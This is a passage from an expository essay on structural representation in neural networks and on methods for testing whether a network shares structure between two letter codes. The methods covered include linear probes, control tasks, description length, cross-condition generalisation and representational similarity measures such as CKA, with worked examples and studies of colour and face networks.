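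Ramsey denied that networks trained only to classify contain structural representations. Facchin thinks whether he was right depends on what the term means. If it refers to simulated processes, Facchin agrees with Ramsey, since such a network only turns signals into labels. If it refers to the arrangement of the network's states, he disagrees, because researchers have repeatedly found that this arrangement resembles the domain. Both judgments could apply to a network that names letters, since its states for the letters might be arranged in a row even if the network never moves from one letter to the next.

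Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representation is a single, familiar type. In a thermometer, the height of the liquid rises with the temperature, so one magnitude represents another. A photograph represents brightness this way across two dimensions of space, and a video adds time. Maley rejects the version based on computations as too weak, because almost any computer program would satisfy it.

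Maley also says which relations count. Suppose someone matches 0 °C with a height of 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, and then invents an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The matching preserves order but doesn't make an analog thermometer, because the heights must increase in the ordinary sense as the temperature does. This requirement avoids Newman's objection, since logic alone doesn't guarantee that heights will meet it. But the restriction to magnitudes seems too narrow. Carnap's railway map is useful for its connections alone, even if every distance on it is wrong. Some roles of letters also depend only on connections, such as whether one letter can follow another in English spelling.

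### Detectors and the requirement of use

Even with the right kind of relation, a correspondence may play no part in what a system does. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the two firing rates then corresponds to the relation between the two frequencies, but the cricket escapes from bats because its cell is in the right state at the right time. This simple detector is a structural representation by a loose definition. Alex Morgan and others have concluded that the notion of structural representation fails to separate maps from detectors.

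Artiga replies that the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. If an injection made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on, instead of 50 times, the cricket would escape just as well. This suggests a general test, adapted from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. The experimenter changes how well the relations correspond, while keeping what each state stands for, and checks whether the system's success changes. A cell that fires faster in brighter light would probably fail the test, because a list of its firing rates and their effects would fully explain how it works. Even the visual cortex might fail. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, but perhaps only because this saves energy on connections. In that case, moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect how well the animal sees.

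Facchin once argued that detectors satisfy the requirements for maps, but he now considers this a mistake. A map is a single object whose parts are arranged like those of its target, and a single state of a detector doesn't have parts arranged that way.

Some very simple systems still pass the test. Bees that have learned to associate yellow with nectar find food because a connection between two of their internal states corresponds to the real connection between yellow and nectar in a field of sunflowers. In a 2018 book that Artiga quotes, Shea also required that relations between states "make a difference to downstream computations or behavior". Artiga takes this to mean that some component must respond to the relation itself, which simple association probably doesn't require. One hypothesis about vision includes such a component. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, the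 cells for "yellow" and "round" may fire in step, and other cells may detect this synchrony.

Systems also differ in how much they use a correspondence. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose distinction Artiga reports, gives the example of numbers on players' shirts. The numbers identify the players, but the sum of two players' numbers has no meaning. Similarly, a network with letters in shared clusters can detect whether two signals are the same letter but can't calculate with the clusters' positions. With shared structure, it could also add steps or compare two letters.

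Artiga doubts that any of these definitions identifies a special kind of representation. A loose definition includes simple detectors, while the extra conditions in a strict one may provide most of the explanation. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use structure to explain what makes something a representation. Maley responds by treating that question as separate from what type of representation something is. The problem is less serious for experiments on networks, because experimenters can check the extra conditions. Artiga's complaint about the networks that Churchland and others discuss is more relevant to such experiments. The states of these networks may correspond to their domain, but it remains to be shown that the networks would do worse if the relations corresponded less well.

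### What relations add to a list

It is surprisingly hard to say what a system gains by using relations. Mann, in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, points out that an unstructured list can replace any structured set of signs without loss of information. The standard measure is mutual information,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

which is how much one learns about *X* on average by observing *Y*. Let *X* be the letter and *Y* the cluster. If J, K, L and M are equally common and each has its own cluster, the sum has four terms of ¼ × log₂ 4, which makes 2 bits. The result is the same whether the clusters lie in a row or at the corners of a tetrahedron.

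The usual view is that structure makes some operations easier. Adding a town to a map fixes its distance from every other town, whereas a list of distances would need a new entry for every existing town. Mann finds this intuitive but says that computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input, doesn't yet support it. In that theory, a problem's difficulty depends on the most efficient method for solving it, even if a given system uses a less efficient one. Mann suggests that showing the benefit of a particular format would require comparing the algorithms that systems actually run.

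A table of answers for counting along the alphabet needs 650 entries. If a network instead represented the letters as evenly spaced points on a circle, one rotation would move each letter to the next, and repeating it would give all 650 answers. A network may or may not find this solution in training.

### A test for shared structure

These accounts suggest a two-part test. A relation between the network's states, specified in advance by the experimenter, must correspond to the roles of the letters, and the network's success must depend on that correspondence.

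Suppose the states for J, K, L and M lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the network finds the next letter by adding 1. An experimenter swaps the positions of K and L and adjusts the output so that the network still names all four letters correctly. Adding 1 now leads from J to L, from L to K, and from K to M. All three answers are wrong, so the network was using the order of the states. If it had stored a separate answer for each letter, the experimenter could have moved each answer along with its letter, and the network would have done as well as before.

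A network with separate clusters for the two codes can pass this test. It might keep Morse and flags in two parallel rows and count correctly along each, using the order of the letters in both codes, perhaps even with the same step. Passing the test separately in each code therefore does not show that the codes share anything. The experimenter also has to check whether the network uses the same states, or at least the same relation between states, for both.

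If the shared clusters are all equally far apart, the distances between them don't reflect alphabetical order. The network could still answer questions about order by storing answers for each cluster, and it could transfer those answers between codes. If it had learned only in Morse to count three letters ahead, it would also do so in flags, because both signals for K lead to the same cluster and so to the same stored answer. Such transfer is evidence against separate clusters for each code, but not evidence for shared structure. To test for shared structure, an experimenter has to leave some questions out of training in every code, such as which letter comes three after K, and see whether the network can work out the answers from what it learned about other letters and steps.

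A table of this kind might still count as structure under Cummins's earlier account if the K state led to the L state, the L state to the M state, and so on. It would not meet Shea's 2018 requirement, as Artiga interprets it, because nothing in the network would respond to a relation between the K and L states.

For structure to be shared across codes, the states that the codes have in common must meet both requirements. A row of clusters in alphabetical order meets only the first. In semaphore, such a row could come from the arm positions alone. If the network only names letters, swapping K and L in the row and adjusting the output to match would not affect its performance.

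## Decoders trained on one code and tested on another

To find out whether a network has the same states for Morse and for flags, an experimenter can train a decoder, called a probe, on the activation vectors for Morse signals and then apply it, unchanged, to the vectors for flags. Because a probe is itself trained, it can learn a labelling that has nothing to do with how the network works, even when only one code is involved.

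### Probes within one code

The experimenter first freezes the network's weights, so that training changes only the probe. For each signal, the probe receives the activation vector *h* from one layer and predicts a label, such as the letter. The linear probe used by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*),

where *A* and *b* hold the probe's own weights and constants. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. With only two labels, such as "vowel" and "consonant", the probe amounts to one weighted sum, and its answer is "vowel" whenever *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

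If a linear probe identifies the letter correctly in 99% of new flag photographs, the layer contains information about which flag is in the photograph, and a weighted sum can extract it. The network may never use this information, and the result is not evidence about how the layer represents Morse. For example, if a layer puts every Morse K at (1, 0) and every flag K at (0, 1), a probe for the flag K can use only the second number and still be right every time.

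A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear method would recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a network that stores a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. A nonlinear method could recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one would need about 20,000, and a typical language model has 4,096. A network with 26 letters and a layer of 500 numbers has the opposite problem, that a linear probe finds too much.

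### Any five letters can pass for vowels

If each letter has one activation vector and the vectors have enough dimensions, a weighted sum can put the alphabet in any order or split it into any two groups. For example, a probe in 25 dimensions has 25 weights and one constant, which are enough to separate A, E, I, O and U perfectly from the other letters as long as the 26 points are in general position. Here that means no flat 24-dimensional surface contains them all. Under the same condition, a probe can be trained to separate B, K, Q, T and X, or any other group, from the rest.

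The engineer Thomas Cover worked out how many splits are possible in general. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked which divisions of a set of points a weighted sum can produce. His later counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, is about boundaries through the origin. As *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains, allowing a constant has the same effect as adding one dimension. For *N* points in general position in *D* dimensions, the number of possible splits is then

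2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *D*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For 26 letters this gives 652 splits in two dimensions, exactly half of all splits in 12 dimensions, and all 2²⁶, or about 67 million, in 25 dimensions.

A real network produces a cluster for each letter rather than a single point. If the clusters are tight, a boundary that fits their centres also fits new photographs of the same letters, so the vowel probe will do well on a conventional test set even if it has only memorised each letter's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same problem with words. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have learned only that this word gets that label.

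### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing each probe with one trained on meaningless labels. They used ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

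| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task but over 20 points more accurate on the meaningless one. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

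Critics soon objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in the control task, so the best model for that task just memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model reached 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. That assumption is clearly false for letters, because any labelling of the alphabet depends only on which letter it is, and a layer that distinguishes the letters contains that information. In 500 dimensions, a linear probe would normally learn the vowels and five random letters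 equally well, so its selectivity would be zero even if the network grouped the vowels together.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that nobody can tell what the probe has exploited. More recent controls target a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when the experimenters patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing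 scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For letters, the shortcut to remove is the letter's identity, and shuffling labels between letters does not remove it.

### How many bits the labels take

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends a small first block of *t*₁ labels without compression, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

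*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y* | *h*),

where each later label *y* gets its probability from the probe trained on the blocks before it. The total is small if a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern. In another version, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the compressed labels, so a complicated probe costs more.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for the control task, whose labels are meaningless. The two tasks differed far more in description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels, including the bits for the probe's weights. This was 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 kilobits for the control task. On the layer below, which has one fixed vector per word, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3% against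 93.7%), but the control labels still took more bits (267 kilobits against 163). Accuracy on that layer was higher for the control task in 8 of 10 probe designs, but description length was never shorter for it.

The method can save fewer bits with an alphabet. There are 65,780 ways to choose five letters out of 26, so listing the vowels takes about 16 bits, and no arrangement of the clusters can save more than that, however many photographs the experimenter has. A saving of ten bits would be hard to dismiss, but a saving of three could be luck, since up to one in eight random groups of five letters could do as well.

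Voita and Titov also tested a version of ELMo with random weights above its lowest layer. Probes still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found a similar result in a simulation whose inputs depended on two hidden coordinates. A linear decoder could already recover both coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 hidden units.

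They then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image network, on artificial scenes with people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions. The positions, however, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's activation vectors, compared with 2% when the network was untrained. Most of the variation in the trained network's vectors therefore had no linear relation to the figures' positions.

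### Moving the probe to another code

Cross-code decoding changes the test set. For the letters J, K, L and M, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the activation vectors from one layer for many Morse examples and many flag examples.
2. Train a probe to name the letter, using only the Morse vectors.
3. Check it on new Morse examples, to make sure that it works at all.
4. Without retraining, apply it to the flag vectors. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.
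5. Repeat in the other direction, from flags to Morse, and do the same with an untrained network.

If the eight clusters are separate and unrelated, each might lie on its own axis. The Morse probe then has weights only on the four Morse axes. Every flag's coordinates on those axes are zero, so the probe gives every letter the same score and performs at chance. If the two codes share clusters, a flag K lies where the Morse K's lie, and the probe classifies it correctly. Neuroscientists have used the same method to compare how readers' brains represent print and Braille.

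Kutluozen and colleagues ran a version of this test with two drawing styles. Each scene appeared both as an underwater world and as a Western, with the figures in the same places. They trained probes to predict positions in one style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The directions that represent position were therefore partly shared between styles, and some of the transfer did not depend on training the network.

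Before the test, they subtracted each style's average vector. This is a sensible way to test whether directions transfer, but it removes any constant difference between the styles. If a network kept Morse and flags in two parallel rows, subtracting the averages would lay one row on top of the other. Even without this step, a probe trained only on Morse would also work on flags, because putting weight on the direction that separates the rows wouldn't improve its accuracy on Morse. Successful cross-code decoding therefore rules out separate clusters with unrelated arrangements, but not separate clusters with parallel ones. To rule those out, the experimenter can train another probe to tell Morse from flags, which should succeed if the clusters are separate and fail if they have merged.

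A probe can fail to transfer between two arrangements even when they are related. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a probe to tell from people's brain activity whether they were on the left or right of the screen in a game. When tested on the position of prey, the probe was right 73% of the time for prey the person had chosen to pursue, but only 32% of the time for other prey. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the second result means that left and right were systematically reversed. Similarly, if a network arranged its flags in reverse order, M, L, K, J, a Morse probe would get them wrong in a regular way.

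### Cross-condition generalisation

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed the same idea into a general measure in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. Some correct responses earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. There were two sets of rules, which the researchers called contexts, so the four images made eight conditions. A coloured frame showed the context on 10% of trials, which the researchers excluded from their analyses. On the other trials, the monkeys had to infer the context from what happened.

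There are 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two groups of four, one of which is by context. For each split, the researchers trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the two left out. The cross-condition generalisation performance is the average test accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the training conditions. Unlike an ordinary test, which uses new trials from the training conditions, this one uses conditions that the classifier was not trained on.

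They also compared directions. If *f*(*c*) is the average activity in condition *c*, each pair made up of a condition *c* from one group and a condition *d* from the other gives the vector

*v* = (*f*(*c*) − *f*(*d*)) / |*f*(*c*) − *f*(*d*)|,

which has length 1. Four such pairs give four vectors. The parallelism score is the average cosine of the six angles between them, for whichever of the 24 possible pairings makes this average largest. In a comparison of two codes, the pairing is already known. The experimenter can take the direction from J to K in Morse and the direction from J to K in flags, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for shared clusters and for parallel rows, and 0 if all the clusters lie on separate axes.

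In recordings of 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, classifiers could decode nearly all 35 groupings, but few generalised to conditions left out of training. Just after an image appeared, classifiers using dorsolateral prefrontal neurons decoded the context with about 90% accuracy in ordinary tests but did no better than guessing on left-out conditions. In the anterior cingulate cortex, accuracy on left-out conditions was about 80% shortly before the image appeared.

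Bernardi and colleagues link this measure to behaviour because generalisation for context dropped significantly when the monkeys made mistakes, while the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant. But the drops were similar in size. In the two frontal areas, generalisation fell by about 0.07 on error trials, and ordinary decoding fell by about 0.06 and 0.05. The main difference is that the estimates for ordinary decoding were much noisier.

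Their experiment with an artificial network is closer to the case of letters. The network received handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and learned to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could decode all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. But it generalised to digits left out of its training only for the two splits the network had learned to report. So testing a classifier on left-out items solves the problem of the vowel probe, at least for a group the network has had to learn.

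### Letters that the probe has never met

In cross-code decoding, a probe is tested on the letters it was trained on, but in a new code. Suppose the Morse and flag representations of each letter share a cluster, and the clusters for J, K, L and M lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. A probe trained to classify the four letters in Morse will then classify all four correctly in flags. A probe trained to separate J and K ("first half") from L and M ("second half") will also transfer perfectly, as will one trained to separate J and M from K and L. The tetrahedron has no order, and the probes transfer because each letter lies in the same place in both codes.

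Leaving out letters gives a different result. Suppose the probe is trained only on J, from the first half, and M, from the second, and then tested on K and L. If the letters lie in a row, with J, K, L and M at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the natural boundary is 1.5, which puts K and L on the correct sides. In the tetrahedron, J is at (1, 0, 0, 0), K at (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The probe's weights are (1, 0, 0, −1), so K and L both score zero and the probe does no better than chance.

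In every test in the table below except the last, the probe learns to separate J from M in Morse. In the last test, it learns to separate the codes using all the letters. The last two columns have shared clusters.

| Test | Separate and unrelated | Two parallel rows | Tetrahedron | One row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of J and M in Morse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| J and M in flags | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
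| K and L in Morse | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| K and L in flags | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Morse or flag? | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the tests on K and L distinguish the row from the tetrahedron. But one pair of letters is weak evidence, because half of all random arrangements would put K on J's side of L. With the whole alphabet, the experimenter can leave out each letter in turn, train a probe to predict the positions of the other 25 as numbers from 1 to 26, and see where it places the missing one. In 500 dimensions, the probe will fit its 25 training letters whether or not the network has learned alphabetical order. It will predict the missing letter's position well only if the vectors are arranged in roughly that order. Repeating the procedure with the order of typewriter keys and with random orders provides the check needed to address Newman's objection.

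These comparisons are also needed because guessing does not produce a correlation of zero. If all 26 clusters are equally far apart, a standard probe places the missing letter at the average position of the other 25. This average falls steadily from 14 when A is missing to 13 when Z is missing, while the true position rises, so the correlation is −1 even though the network encodes no order.

A probe can still do well because of patterns in the signals themselves. Semaphore arm positions mostly follow alphabetical order, so a probe trained on most semaphore letters could work out the missing ones from the arm positions alone. Running the same test on the raw inputs would reveal this. Another check is to train the probe on semaphore and test it on the missing letters as signal flags, whose colours don't obviously follow the alphabet.

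Alternatively, the network's own training labels may have created the pattern. Bernardi and colleagues left the digit 7 out of their classifier's training, but the network had already learned that 7 is odd. They make a similar point about their monkeys, which had met every condition many times. If a network has learned to label all 26 letters as vowels or consonants, a vowel probe will probably generalise to letters left out of the probe's training because the network has already grouped the vowels together. For a stricter test, the experimenter would also leave those letters out when training the network on vowels and consonants, while still teaching it to name them.

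A probe may do poorly only because it has the wrong form. If the alphabet wraps around from Z to A, the letters may lie on a circle, and no single weighted sum rises steadily all the way round. The probe should then predict two numbers for the *n*th letter, cos(2π*n*/26) and sin(2π*n*/26), which give its position on the circle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that when a network packs many concepts into few dimensions, a linear probe can be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts and still fail on a new one. So if a network stores letter, code, speed and weather in too few dimensions, a linear probe trained on Morse could miss the order of the letters in flags even if both codes share it.

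## Comparing distances between letters

An experimenter can also compare two codes without training a probe, by checking whether the distances between the network's representations of letters are similar in both. If the network arranges the letters in the same way, letters that lie close together in Morse also lie close together in flags. Neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis. It avoids the problem of a decoder having too much freedom, but two systems can have similar distances for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about letters.

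### Distance matrices

For each code, the experimenter averages the activation vectors for each letter and calculates the distance between every pair of averages, *D*ᵢⱼ = |*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|. With 26 letters this gives 325 distances. If *D* is the matrix for Morse and *E* the matrix for flags, the score is the correlation

*r* = Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *D̄*)(*E*ᵢⱼ − *Ē*) / √[Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *D̄*)² × Σ(*E*ᵢⱼ − *Ē*)²],

where the sums run over the 325 pairs and *D̄* and *Ē* are the average distances. Many researchers replace the distances with their ranks first, so that only their order matters.

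As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*, comparing activity patterns directly would require matching each neuron or unit in one system with a counterpart in the other. Comparing distance matrices doesn't, so the method works for two brain regions, two species, or a brain and a network. Overall size doesn't matter either. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses the example of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could have similar layouts despite their very different areas.

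One of the two matrices can come from a hypothesis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a model by comparing the distance matrix it predicts with a measured one. For alphabetical order, the predicted matrix could contain the number of steps between each pair of letters, such as 1 for J and K and 3 for J and M.

### Three measures applied to four letters

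Machine-learning researchers often use two related measures. Let *X* be a table with one row per letter, containing its average Morse vector, and let *Y* be the same for flags. In both tables, subtract from each column its own average. Write ‖*X*‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Linear centred kernel alignment is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

which runs from 0 to 1. For the Procrustes distance, the experimenter scales both tables so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1 and then turns one arrangement until it fits the other as closely as possible:

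*d* = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖,

where *Q* can be any rotation or reflection. A perfect fit gives 0 and the worst possible fit gives √2, or about 1.41.

All three measures stay the same if someone moves, rotates, reflects or uniformly enlarges either arrangement. The correlation also stays the same if every distance grows by the same amount. If it is computed on ranks, it stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in order.

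Suppose the Morse clusters for J, K, L and M lie in a row at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the flag clusters lie on a staircase at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). For the pairs JK, JL, JM, KL, KM and LM, the Morse distances are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, and the flag distances are 1, 1.41, 2.24, 1, 1.41 and 1. Their correlation is 0.98. The table compares the Morse row with this staircase and other arrangements of the flags.

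| Arrangement of the flags | Correlation of distances | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row J, K, L, M, at twice the size | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row M, L, K, J | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staircase | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Tetrahedron | Undefined | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Row K, M, J, L | −0.80 | 0 | 1.41 |

The reversed row gets a perfect score on every measure, although a probe trained on Morse would get the flags wrong. All distances in the tetrahedron are equal, so there is no variation to correlate. Its CKA with a row is still 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

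### When kernel alignment misleads

CKA is known to be biased upward when a layer's vectors are long and there are few items. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, the expected score is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*), where *p* is the length of each vector and *n* is the number of items. For 26 letters and vectors of length 500, this is 0.95. Random vectors in 500 dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the two layers have similar geometry, which produces a high CKA score. The correlation of distances would be close to zero here because it subtracts the average distance first. Corrected versions of CKA remove most of the bias.

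Another weakness is that squaring gives a distant letter great influence. Suppose 25 letters lie in a row, in unrelated orders in the two codes. In both codes, Q lies off to the side, ten times as far from the centre of the row as a typical letter. CKA is then about 0.94. If instead the 25 letters have the same order in both codes, but Q lies off to the side in one and at the centre of the row in the other, CKA is about 0.25. A linear probe could still name every letter. Distant letters also distort the ordinary correlation of distances, which is about 0.90 in the first case, but using ranks reduces this to about 0.2.

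Topological variants address another problem, which is that bending the arrangement changes the long distances even when every letter keeps its neighbours. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets a threshold and replaces distances below it with 0 and the rest with 1. With a threshold of 1.2, the row and the staircase have identical matrices, in which only J and K, K and L, and L and M are close. This version suits a role such as "is next to", but the experimenter also has to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

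### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

The best-known early use of the method on artificial networks was part of the dispute about whether two networks can share contents. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample, they kept 12 of the measurements of its light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species.

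- The *real* encoding had 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The *binary* encoding wrote each of the 12 values as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The *Gaussian* encoding used five inputs for each value, and each input responded most strongly to a different part of the range.
- The *sequential* encoding ignored the light. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and used the three digits as inputs, so sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

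The sequential encoding was not entirely arbitrary because the samples were sorted by colour. The first 115 were red and the next 120 yellow, so a sample's number carried information about its colour.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They trained on 523 samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop. For each network, they then computed the distance between the hidden-layer vectors of every pair of the 627 samples (196,251 pairs) and correlated these distances between networks.

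Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with the binary, real and Gaussian encodings. They were somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different "sensory systems" can represent the world in similar ways.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using a fuller version of the real encoding with 61 numbers and a variation of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. The others agreed closely with networks of different sizes trained on the same encoding, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both encodings. Their hidden layers did not copy the input, since the correlations between input and hidden distances averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential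 one. The correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training. They published an extended version of the work in 2000.

### How much of the agreement came from the labels

Three of the four encodings were already similar at the input. Distances between letters in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Laakso and Cottrell had expected much lower values. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others, so comparisons with it are the best test of whether networks represent letters similarly despite different encodings. Those comparisons showed the weakest agreement.

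The five labels could also produce much of the agreement by themselves. If every network puts samples of one colour close together and samples of different colours far apart, all the distance matrices contain the same blocks of small and large distances. Suppose samples of the same colour coincide exactly, and the distances between different colours are unrelated in the two networks. The expected correlation is then

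*r* = *p* / (*p* + (*s*/*m*)²),

where *p* is the share of pairs with the same colour, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between different colours.

With five groups of similar size, *p* is about 0.2. The three hidden units span a cube, and trained networks tend to push their activation vectors into its corners and edges, as Townsend (2023) shows for colour networks in *Representation in Neural Networks*. If each colour occupies a different corner, chosen at random, *m* is about 1.28 and *s* about 0.27, which gives a correlation of about 0.82. So the correlations above 0.8 between encodings could arise even if the networks had nothing in common except which samples they grouped as the same colour. The higher correlations within an encoding suggest some further similarity, but those networks also had identical inputs. By the same reasoning, the correlation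 of 0.3 in the second experiment suggests that at least some networks had not yet formed tight colour clusters, which fits Laakso and Cottrell's explanation.

### Townsend's comparison of categories

Averaging the samples in each category before measuring distances removes the blocks. With five colours, this leaves only ten distances, none between samples of the same colour. In a master's thesis, Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments with similar results, then applied this stricter comparison to new networks. Some learned to recognise people in photographs, using one dataset of 10 people and another of 15. Another 660 classified colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation.

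| Average correlation between networks | Faces, 80 hidden units | Faces, 5 to 25 hidden units | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.94 and 0.88 | 0.83 and 0.74 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Category averages | 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The smaller face networks appear to represent the faces similarly by Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, but comparing the relations between people shows that these were almost entirely different from one network to the next. The networks all placed photographs of the same person close together. In the terms used for letters, they had the same clusters but arranged them differently.

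The colour networks agreed on the arrangement. Townsend also compared them with simple models of human colour judgements, in which hues lie on a circle and levels of lightness and saturation lie on lines. The average correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97, although the networks had learned only to name categories. When networks learned different tasks from the same inputs, their distances correlated at only 0.07 to 0.57, so the task had a large effect.

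Townsend takes these results to support the view that networks represent through structural resemblance. But the inputs could explain much of the resemblance. When Townsend averaged the raw light measurements by category, the distances between the averages already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layers. Light from a red sample is physically more like light from a yellow one than a random numbering of colours would suggest. Training on labels alone favours no particular order, so the inputs are the obvious source of the colour order. A network could get alphabetical order from semaphore in the same way. Finding out what training added would require testing whether the hidden layers still match the colour model after controlling for the input distances.

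### Similar distances from different features

Confounds can raise the score even when two systems respond to entirely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their simplest example, one system measures the distance between two points and the other measures the angle between them from the origin. The systems largely agree when the points cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), because these clusters are far apart and lie in different directions. They disagree when the points cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8), because these clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test items a modulation effect.

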